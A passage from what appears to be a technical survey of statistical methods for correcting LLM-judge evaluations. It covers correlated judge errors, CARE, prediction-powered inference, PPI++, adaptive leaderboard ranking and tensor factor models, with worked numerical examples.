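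Other measurements also show a large overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. People would also be drawn to a tempting wrong option, so these figures overstate how much of the overlap is specific to language models.

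Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from other work. Errors also correlate partly because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong at once.

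Kim and colleagues found that stronger models share more of their errors, even after allowing for developer and size, so the problem may not fade as models improve. They also showed that when a model marks other models' answers against its own, it gives credit for mistakes it would have made itself. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and underrates stronger models because it marks some of their correct answers as wrong.

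*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern with more recent judges. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. The correlation estimate is rough (0.42 to 0.68) because such accurate judges make few errors to compare. Errors were less correlated among five small open models (0.20) and between those models and the large commercial ones (0.07). A mixed panel of 11 judges counted as 3.8 independent votes.

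A panel can have more effective votes and still do worse. The three large models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel reached 91.5%. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so a panel of independent but poor judges can have a high one. Conversely, the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shops, counted as only 2.6 effective votes, but together they still beat each individual judge.

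How many votes a panel of judges is worth also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges counted as about two votes when each verdict was simply right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce how people's answers split between the options, the same judges were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues also raised the accuracy of small panels of the most accurate judges by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing one or two members that repeated the others, even though the replacements ranked 15th or lower on their own.

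The easiest precaution is to count items instead of votes when calculating uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one RewardBench category, each pair with votes from ten judge setups (five small models with two prompts each). A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples. A test that first averaged the votes on each pair found a significant difference in 52%. The first test's extra findings came from counting the same evidence several times. In two other categories, the tests differed in at most 2% of samples.

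Counting items corrects the error bars, but not a bias that all the judges share, such as a taste for long answers.

### Separating quality from a shared habit

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove the shared error itself. Their model has a hidden factor for quality and one or more hidden confounders, which are features such as length that affect several judges' scores without being part of quality. It also allows direct links between particular judges, for example two versions of the same model. The full method, CARE-Tensor, works as follows when quality and a single confounder are each either high or low:

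1. Calculate the covariances between the judges' scores and invert the matrix. In the inverse, called the precision matrix Θ, an entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated for fixed scores of all the other judges.
2. Split Θ into S − L. The matrix S holds the direct links and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The matrix L holds the effects of the hidden factors and has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. The fit minimises ½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗), where the first penalty favours few links and the second favours few factors.
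3. Use S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong links between groups.
4. Take one judge from each group, multiply their three scores for each item and average the products over all items. Doing this for every such trio fills a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
5. Break the tensor down into four parts, one for each combination of quality q and confounder c:

   T = Σ π_qc · μ⁽¹⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽²⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽³⁾_qc.

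Here π_qc is how common the combination is, μ⁽¹⁾_qc lists the first group's average scores in that case, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next.
6. Decide which two of the four parts stand for high quality. Bayes' rule then turns any item's scores into a probability that its quality is high.

The method needs three groups for the same reason that the original calculation needed three sources.

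CARE-SVD is a simpler version for numerical scores. It assumes that the scores and hidden factors are jointly normally distributed, in which case the products of three scores contain no further information. It therefore stops after the second step and obtains the factors from the main directions (eigenvectors) of L.

Both versions need strong conditions. CARE-Tensor needs groups that are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed, and the four combinations of quality and confounder must produce clearly different scores. In a simulation, a random grouping made the error more than ten times larger. CARE-SVD needs hidden factors that are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns, as when each judge responds to only one factor. If every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones, the two patterns overlap and the condition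 fails. This overlap can be large, so Zhao and colleagues' proof that small violations cause small errors may not help here.

CARE was tested on 12 public benchmarks with panels of small models as judges. On the six that use numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time. The largest reduction, 26.8% relative to majority voting, was on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. Majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and the reduction on UltraFeedback relative to a plain average was 9%.

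Either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor came first on five of the six benchmarks with classifications or preferences, but the choice between them mattered a lot. On SHP, a set of human preferences between responses, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, a plain average 63.4% and CARE-SVD 54.3%. On one of the preference sets, Dawid and Skene's method was right only 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a majority vote, as we would expect if the judges shared errors.

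Zhao and colleagues describe CARE as needing no correct answers, but they chose the penalties that performed best on the 15% of each dataset reserved for validation, which required them. A developer without correct answers would have to guess the penalties and could get worse results.

### Which factor is quality?

The judges' scores alone can't identify which hidden factor is quality, because the model would fit exactly as well if the analyst swapped the names "quality" and "length". By default, CARE treats the strongest shared factor as quality, assuming that quality affects all judges while a confounder affects fewer of them or affects them less. If all the judges respond most strongly to length, CARE will treat length as quality, and the final scores will favor long answers more consistently than any single judge did.

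Zhao and colleagues showed this in a simulation where, of every 12 judge scores, eight depended only on the confounder, three only on quality and one on both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards that of a coin flip. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but in this test it received the correct grouping of the judges and used a few labelled items to decide which parts indicated high quality.

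The default did work on the paper's real data. The strongest factor predicted human ratings better than any other on all six scoring benchmarks, although on two of them it was the only sizable factor. Another experiment is harder to interpret. Two human raters and a program that scored answers by length were added to a panel of ten models. The program had a loading (a measure of how strongly a judge is tied to a factor) of 0.74 on the second factor and 0.10 on the first, so CARE did separate length from the rest. But the human raters' loadings on the first factor, which is supposed to represent quality, were only 0.34, while Mistral 7B's was 0.80. Individual people's ratings are noisy, which may explain the difference. The difference could also mean that the factor is partly a taste that the models share and people don't.

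The remedy is an anchor sample, a small set of items that both the automated judges and human raters have scored. CARE can then choose the factor that agrees best with the human ratings. Choosing between two factors takes far fewer labels than estimating every judge's error rates. If one factor has a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings and the other 0.2, 100 items will nearly always be enough to identify the right one. An anchor sample can't separate quality from length in a factor that blends them, and if the human raters also like long answers, matching their ratings will reward length. But the merged score then at least reflects the preferences of people the developer chose.

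An anchor may also show that no correction is needed. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and three stricter rules for deciding which of a panel's verdicts to keep. They chose majority voting on all eight factuality datasets they tried.

### Correlated experts

Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another, for instance because they trained at the same hospital. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) models people and software together. It aims to predict the majority vote of a fixed group of experts while asking as few of them as possible. Because the target is that vote, the method doesn't need to identify which factor represents quality.

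Each expert has a hidden probability of choosing each label for a given image. The model converts these probabilities, and those from the classifier, to log-odds and assumes that together they follow a multivariate normal distribution:

z ~ N(μ, Σ).

The covariance matrix Σ describes which experts tend to lean the same way. After seeing the classifier's output and perhaps a few votes, the program simulates the missing votes many times and counts how often each label wins. It then asks the expert whose vote should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and stops once the estimated chance of a wrong prediction falls below a set limit. An expert who nearly always agrees with a colleague who has already voted is therefore a poor choice, however accurate.

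Kelly and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. Their method predicted every majority vote correctly after asking an average of 2.55 radiologists per image, while an adapted version of an earlier method needed 3.16. It takes at least three votes to be certain of a majority of five, so the model must often have stopped before that point and still been right. Its estimates of its own error rate were usually accurate to within one percentage point.

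*Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a related model for classifiers alone, with independence as a special case. It shows that combining even highly correlated classifiers can justify some extra confidence, so overlapping votes should still count, but with less weight.

A model of every correlation needs many more parameters as the panel grows. Five radiologists and one classifier have 15 pairwise correlations on a yes-or-no question, and a panel of 30 would have 435. Kelly and colleagues tested only small groups on images with at most four labels, and suggest a low-rank structure for larger problems. Their method also needs the same identifiable experts to return repeatedly, so it suits a hospital or a standing panel of specialists much better than a crowd of anonymous users.

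## Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

In the example from the first section, people preferred system A to system B in 120 of 200 comparisons, and an automated judge picked A in 7,000 of 10,000 others. To measure how far the judge's choices differ from people's, the developer also runs the judge on the 200 human-labelled pairs, which then serve as an anchor sample.

| Anchor pairs | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
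|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| People prefer B | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The judge picks A in 69% of these pairs, about as often as in the larger set, and agrees with people on 150 of the 200. One way to use the table is to estimate the judge's error rates and calculate which human win rate would produce its 70%. Another is to measure the average gap between the judge and people and subtract it. (Anchors can also help fit a model with several hidden factors, which the next section covers.)

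### Misclassification correction

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It takes the first section's formula for the judge's win rate, TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), and solves it for π, the human win rate:

π = (judge's rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge picks A in 104 of the 120 pairs where people prefer A (0.867) and in 34 of the 80 where people prefer B (0.425). The corrected win rate is therefore (0.70 − 0.425) / (0.867 − 0.425) = 62.3%.

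This removes most of the judge's error, but the standard error is 6.5 points, nearly twice the 3.5 points of the 200 human votes alone. The false positive rate comes from only 80 pairs, so it could easily be five points off. The formula then divides the resulting error by TPR − FPR, which is 0.44 here. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose votes are unrelated to people's preferences, so the formula magnifies errors more when the judge is weaker.

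The formula also leaves out good evidence. It uses the human votes only to sort the pairs into two groups, and never uses the fact that people preferred A in 60% of the pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no model of the judge's errors. On the anchors, people chose A 9 points less often than the judge did, so PPI lowers the judge's 70% to 61%. If the anchors are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, whatever causes the gap.

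The gap is an average of 200 differences: +1 for the 16 pairs where only people chose A, −1 for the 34 where only the judge did, and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.242, almost the same as the 0.240 of the human votes. The standard error is therefore 3.5 points, so adding the 10,000 judge votes makes the estimate no more precise than using the human votes alone.

The trouble is that plain PPI treats each judge vote as if it were worth a whole human vote. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

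estimate = human rate on anchors + λ × (judge's rate on large set − judge's rate on anchors).

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight here is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 60% + 0.49 × (70% − 69%) = 60.5%, with a standard error of 3.1 points.

The anchors contain slightly fewer pairs that the judge awards to A than the large set does, so they probably understate how often people prefer A. In the table, people preferred A in 75.4% of the pairs that the judge gave to A, and in 25.8% of the others. A judge vote for A raises the chance of a human vote for A by about 50 percentage points, and the weight comes from this difference. Post-stratifying by the judge's verdict gives the same answer, 0.70 × 75.4% + 0.30 × 25.8% = 60.5%.

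| Method | A's win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Worth in human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 60.0% | 3.5 | 53.2% to 66.8% | 200 |
| Misclassification correction | 62.3% | 6.5 | 49.5% to 75.0% | about 55 |
| PPI | 61.0% | 3.5 | 54.1% to 67.9% | 195 |
| PPI++ | 60.5% | 3.1 | 54.5% to 66.5% | 255 |

### How correlation determines the gain

Write n for the number of anchors and N for the number of other judge votes. Let V_h and V_j be the variances of a single human vote and a single judge vote, and C their covariance. The variance of the weighted estimate is

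V_h/n − 2λC/n + λ²V_j(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance of the human votes alone, the second is what the judge saves, and the third is the noise that the judge's votes add. The sum is smallest at λ = C / (V_j(1 + n/N)), where it equals

(V_h/n) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's vote and the human vote on the same pair. In the example, C is 0.52 − 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.106, so ρ is 0.47 and ρ² is 0.22. The variance falls by 21%, as it would with 27% more human labels. Even unlimited judge votes would only be equivalent to 28% more human labels.

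The reduction in human labels depends on the square of the judge's correlation with them (ρ²), so a mediocre judge saves very few. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by 90% requires 0.95. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size.

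The percentage of items on which the judge and people agree is a poor substitute for the correlation between their votes. If people prefer A in 95% of comparisons, a judge that always picks A agrees with them 95% of the time, but its votes have no correlation with theirs and don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The same algebra explains why the misclassification correction did so badly. With unlimited judge votes, the anchors are worth n/(1 − ρ²) human votes under PPI++ and nρ²/(1 − ρ²) under the misclassification correction, which is exactly n fewer. In effect, the correction keeps the 55 or so votes' worth of information that the judge adds and discards the original 200. It beats the human votes alone only if ρ² is above one half. If the two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time to meet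 that condition.

*Noisy but Valid* derives a more general condition of this kind for testing whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. In its experiments, tests based on PPI were usually more likely to pass a system that met the limit. The paper still recommends estimating the judge's error rates, because they show a developer what is wrong with the judge, which a single weight does not. Both kinds of correction also apply to attack success rates, with complications that a later section covers.

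### Comparisons of the two methods

The order in the table holds generally for two-way verdicts and large random samples. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, under these conditions, PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than the misclassification correction unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that estimating the win rate and both error rates jointly by maximum likelihood is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples, and that no other well-behaved estimator can be more precise with the same information.

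Their simulations used 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1% to 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the misclassification correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or more often.

Results were less encouraging on real votes from Arena. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of systems, each with 400 to 500 human votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 runs, they used a random tenth of the human votes as anchors. In several of the six combinations of judge and pair, the nominal 90% interval around the raw judge score never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76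 to 96 points for the misclassification correction. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been 23 to 26 points wide, so adding the judge scores made the intervals wider. J was only 0.14 in half of the combinations.

When the judge gives ratings, using a single weight means assuming that each extra point from the judge corresponds to the same change in the human score. If a judge's 3 is far better than its 2 but its 2 is hardly better than its 1, estimating the average human score separately for each judge rating is more precise. Chen and colleagues found that this narrowed the intervals in simulations with such uneven ratings, though PPI and PPI++ remained valid.

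### What the anchors must represent

PPI and PPI++ need anchors drawn at random from the target population. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs on which people prefer A and 100 on which they prefer B, to measure both error rates equally well. With the error rates above, the judge would pick A in 64.6% of these pairs and people in 50%. PPI would subtract this 14.6-point difference and estimate 55.4%, while PPI++ would estimate 52.6%. The misclassification correction would still estimate 62.3%, because the judge's error rates within each group have not changed.

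Its one real advantage is that the anchors don't need the same share of A wins as the target, as long as the error rates carry over. They may not carry over if the anchors are easier to judge than the target pairs or come from other systems. If the anchors differ from the target in known ways, weights like those Guerdan and colleagues use can correct either method, provided the anchors cover every kind of item in the target.

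If error rates carried over, a developer could also save a lot of money by measuring them once and reusing them for every new system. Lee and colleagues showed that this is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is truly good. If it depends on anything else about the system, even a small difference in error rates can distort the corrected score. Suppose the false positive rate for a new system is 5 points higher than on the anchors, and 40% of its comparisons are true losses. The win rate the judge reports then rises by 2 points. The correction divides this by J, which gives an error of 4.5 points if J is 0.44 and 20 points if J is 0.1.

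Fiedler found errors of this size in a test with a known answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark, and two larger models judged the answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

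| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate anchors | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse. PPI++ favoured the right model, but its interval missed the true lead. The likely cause is an unlucky anchor sample, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the anchor labels when the judge is this weak.

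Fiedler advises reporting confidence intervals for each system's J and for the difference in J between systems. A clear difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but failing to find one is weak evidence that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

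PPI++ can't avoid the problem by using anchors from another system. Fiedler shows that it would then need a weight of 1/J to remain unbiased, which turns it back into the misclassification correction. In the A/B example, 1/J is about 2.3, while the best weight was 0.49. A developer who wants the reliability of PPI++ therefore has to pay for new human labels for every system.

### A limit on the labels saved

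Developers most want to evaluate new systems, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly raw scores can fail in that case. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other systems against its own answers. One system gets all of those right plus half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. A better system gets all of those right plus three quarters of the rest, so its true accuracy is 95%. The judge marks a system wrong whenever the system correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the first scores 90% and the second 85%. If every system is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's scores reverse the whole ranking.

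Their main theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge verdicts it uses.

Suppose a system answers correctly 90% of the time, and a judge grades those answers correctly 90% of the time. The judge's verdicts correlate best with the truth if its only mistakes are failing correct answers. It then fails 20% of answers, half of them wrongly. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 human labels alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, this maximum approaches 2.

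The theorem assumes randomly chosen human labels, true scores that are pass or fail, and a correction that is unbiased for any pattern of judge errors. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. In experiments on MMLU (a set of exam questions) and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues seldom saw gains above 2, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

For win rates, the limit rarely applies as stated. The judge in the A/B example agrees with people 75% of the time, well above A's win rate of 60%, so the theorem would allow a gain above 2. The gain is lower there because human votes are hard to predict. If two people's votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, no judge can reach a ρ² above 0.4 with a single person's vote, so the gain cannot exceed 1.67. *PRBench* found a κ of 0.589 between experts, and at that level of agreement the ceiling would be about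 2.4.

The savings can be smaller still when testing whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analysed 20 comparisons between versions of AI agents whose true results came from running the tasks. On two of its three benchmarks, the typical gain in estimating the difference between versions was about half the gain in estimating a single version's score, and on the third it was even less. The paper recommends using judges for cheap screening and collecting new labels for both versions on the same tasks before any important release decision.

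### Using more than the judge's average

PPI++ gives the judge one weight for all items, but a judge can be good at some and bad at others. Suppose the judge's votes correlate with people's at 0.6 on coding prompts and −0.6 on poetry, with equal numbers of each and evenly matched systems. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the judge a weight of zero. With separate weights for coding and poetry, each human label would be as informative as 1.56 labels used without the judge.

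Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, see such mixtures as a central reason the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. Their method uses the anchors to learn where the judge is informative and relies on its verdicts only there, which in this example would mean ignoring its verdicts on poetry. It applies the same filter to the anchors and the other items, so the estimate stays unbiased. They prove that their method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples. With few anchors, the filter is likely to be the weak point, since the method has to learn where to trust the judge from the same scarce labels.

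Another option is to accept a little bias by assuming values for the judge's error rates instead of estimating them. If the exact rates were known, the 200 human votes and 10,000 judge votes in the A/B example would give a standard error of about 1 point, as good as 2,400 human votes. *Noisy but Valid* calls the loss from having to estimate these rates the oracle gap. But assuming them is risky, because a false positive rate set 5 points too high would move the estimate by about 4 points, and more judge votes would not correct the error.

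Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use ranges in place of exact values. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, works as follows:

1. Count how often the judge was right and wrong on the anchors, separately for items that people passed and failed.
2. Turn each error rate into a range that contains the true rate with 75% probability, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely.
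3. Find the failure rate and error rates that make the anchors and the judge's other verdicts most probable, with the error rates confined to these ranges.

The ranges narrow as the number of anchors grows. For the A/B judge, the true positive rate can range from about 0.82 to 0.90 and the false positive rate from about 0.36 to 0.49. An unconstrained fit gives rates of 0.87 and 0.44, which are already within these ranges, so the limits don't change the estimate of 60.5%, the same as with PPI++. The limits affect the estimate when the large set of judge votes would otherwise move the rates far from those measured on the anchors.

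Shen and colleagues tested this on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chat model. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, fell by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, equivalent to adding about 10% more human labels. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the chat answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. The split probably helped more than the limits because it adds information about where the judge is reliable, while the limits come from anchors that the fit already uses. The theory covers only fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from the same anchors, so a developer who needs a guaranteed error rate for a safety decision should still prefer an unbiased method.

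### Ranking many systems from adaptively collected votes

Leaderboard platforms show people some pairs of systems more often than others, such as close rivals, new systems or current leaders, partly in response to earlier votes. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the votes poorly, its scores depend on how often each pair is compared, so changing those frequencies can change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same.

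*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) introduces PP-Rank, which combines prediction-powered inference (PPI) with a correction for the platform's adaptive choice of pairs. The platform records the probability π_t with which it chose each pair, and PP-Rank weights each human vote by 1/π_t. A vote on a pair that had a 1% chance of appearing counts 100 times, so on average every pair has equal influence.

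For a comparison of systems i and j, let g be the result (1 if i wins, 0 if j wins) minus the predicted probability σ(s_i − s_j), credited to i and debited from j. PP-Rank looks for scores at which these credits and debits balance:

(1/N) Σ λ_a g(judge) + (1/T) Σ (1/π_t) [g(human) − λ_a g(judge)] = 0.

The first sum runs over all pairs of systems on N prompts without human votes, and the second runs over the T human votes. As in PPI, the judge's contributions cancel on average, which leaves the human preferences. The weight λ_a can differ from pair to pair, so the method can use the judge heavily for some pairs and hardly at all for others. If all the weights are zero, the method uses only the human votes.

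The guarantees require that prompts come from a fixed distribution, that every pair keeps some minimum chance of appearing, that the platform's method of choosing pairs stabilizes over time, and that it chooses each pair before seeing the vote. The platform controls most of these conditions, but its users' prompts may well change over the months.

PP-Rank also reports a range of possible ranks for each system. It calculates intervals for the score differences between systems so that they are all correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the intervals place three of ten systems above a given one and two below it, its rank is between 4 and 8. These ranges can be very wide when they are based on human votes alone. In October 2026, the top system on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a range of 1 to 29.

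Sargent and colleagues tested the method on ten systems with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge assessed. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true score difference for whichever pair of systems had the worst coverage.

| How the platform mostly picks pairs | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
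| Among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Close scores first | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

PPI++ fails here because it assumes random sampling, so its narrower intervals surround the wrong value. PPI++ does work under Arena's 2024 rule because that rule spreads votes almost evenly over the pairs. PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with weighted human votes alone. When the platform chose pairs to identify the best system, PP-Rank identified it with confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for the weighted human votes.

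The gains on a real leaderboard would probably be smaller. Sargent and colleagues used a reward model in place of voters, and they scaled the judge's scores to match it on a fifth of the prompts before the test began. They also used one weight for all pairs, so this experiment does not show what separate weights would add.

A good judge also lets a platform show expensive or weak systems less often without losing precision. In a simulation with four systems at real prices, a perfect judge reduced the cost by 53%. A judge whose predictions correlated at 0.71 with the true preference probabilities reduced it by 14%, and one with a correlation of 0.32 reduced it by 2%. The platform still needs human votes on each pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing people a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate at the usual speed, because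 even a very accurate judge cannot predict every individual vote.

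## Learning shared factors from automated ratings and fitting them to people

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, such as A's win rate over all prompts. It helps little with a single prompt, because hardly any prompt has enough human votes to measure the judge's error on it. A developer may still want to know which system is better at drug questions, or which prompts a cheaper system could handle.

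A statistical model can learn from automated ratings how systems differ and what each prompt requires. A small sample of human ratings then determines how much people value each of those differences, so the automated judges don't need to share people's preferences.

### A score for every system, prompt and rater

Maia Polo and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a model in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*. It gives system i on prompt j, as seen by rater k, the score

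Ψ_ijk = Σ_r Θ_ir · A_jr · Γ_kr,

where the sum runs over R factors, which work roughly like skills. Θ_ir is how good the system is at skill r, A_jr is how much the prompt calls for that skill, and Γ_kr is how much the rater values it. The scores fill a tensor with one layer per rater, and all the people together count as a single rater. CARE also breaks down a tensor, but it looks for one quality factor and discards the rest, whereas this model keeps every factor and lets human labels decide what each is worth.

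An ordered logit with separate cutoffs for each rater links the scores to the judgements, so automated judges can rate answers one at a time while people compare them in pairs.

The fit has two stages:

1. Fit the systems, the prompts, and the judges' weights and cutoffs to the automated ratings alone.
2. Keep the systems and prompts fixed, and fit people's weights and cutoffs to the human labels.

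The second stage is an ordinary regression with few unknowns. With ten factors and a five-point scale, it estimates ten weights and four cutoffs, regardless of the number of prompts. An optional third stage, fine-tuning, adjusts all the parameters to the human labels in small steps and stops when predictions for held-out labels get worse. Maia Polo and colleagues report that fine-tuning rarely harms predictions and helps most when each prompt has at least a few human labels. But fine-tuning invalidates the standard confidence intervals, which treat the systems' and prompts' parameters as fixed.

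### An example with two factors

Suppose answers differ only in accuracy and style. System A is more accurate, system B writes better, and two automated judges rate both.

| | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of system A | 2 | 1 |
| Skill of system B | 1 | 2 |
| Demand of a question about a drug dose | 1 | 0.5 |
| Demand of a travel article | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights of the style judge | 0.2 | 1 |
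| Weights of the balanced judge | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of people | 1 | 0.2 |

On the dose question, A's score with people is 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.1, and B's is 1 × 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2. A leads by 0.9, so people prefer it to B 71% of the time. The same calculation gives A's lead and win rate in the other cases.

| | Style judge | Balanced judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose question | −0.3 (43%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.9 (71%) |
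| Travel article | −0.9 (29%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.3 (57%) |

Both judges prefer B's travel article but people prefer A's, so no average of the two judges' scores could predict the human result. However, subtracting the style judge's score from 1.2 times the balanced judge's score gives people's score, which for the travel article is 1.2 × (−0.5) − (−0.9) = 0.3. The style judge is useful because it shows how much of the balanced judge's verdict is due to style.

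The second stage finds people's weights from their votes. If a is their weight on accuracy and s their weight on style, the two human win rates give

a − 0.5s = 0.9 and 0.5a − s = 0.3,

so a is 1 and s is 0.2. The model can now predict votes on a prompt that no person has judged. For a news summary that demands accuracy and style equally (1 each), A's lead is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or a win rate of 69%. If the human win rates came from 100 votes on each of the first two prompts, the 95% interval for the news summary runs from about 60% to 77%. That is about as narrow as if 100 people had voted on the news summary itself, and the same 200 votes provide an estimate for every other prompt as well.

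### What the model assumes

The model's most basic assumption is low rank, meaning that a few factors account for nearly all the differences between scores. If a system does unusually well on one prompt for reasons that affect no other prompt, the model's predictions will mostly leave out that advantage.

The proof that the data determine the parameters also requires every combination of system, prompt and rater to have some chance of being observed. Real datasets can fail to meet this condition. In the LMArena data described below, each prompt has answers from only two of the ten systems, so the model has to infer how the other eight would have done.

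The factors must also vary enough. Joseph Kruskal's theorem from 1977 makes this precise using the Kruskal rank of a table, the largest number k such that any k of its columns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The breakdown into factors is unique, apart from their order and scale, if

k_Θ + k_A + k_Γ ≥ 2R + 2.

With two factors, the total has to reach 6 and each table can contribute at most 2, so the accuracy column cannot be a multiple of the style column in any of the three tables. The example passes this test, but it would fail with the style judge alone, because two columns with one entry each are always multiples of each other. It would also fail with twenty judges that all weighted accuracy and style in the same ratio. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that a unique breakdown is impossible unless every table has a Kruskal rank of at least 2. Rhodes (2009),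 in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, adds that the full inequality is sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that does not satisfy it may still have a unique solution.

Maia Polo and colleagues don't require the fit to have a unique solution, because they don't need to interpret the factors, only to predict well. This is harmless when solutions differ only in the order or scale of the factors, because the second stage adjusts for both. But if the factors themselves can differ, two solutions that fit the judges' ratings equally well can predict different human votes. This may matter in one of their tests, which used ten factors, four systems and eight judges. The inequality then requires a total of 22, and the tables can contribute at most 4, 10 and 8, so it holds only if all three reach their maximum.

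### When no judge responds to something people value

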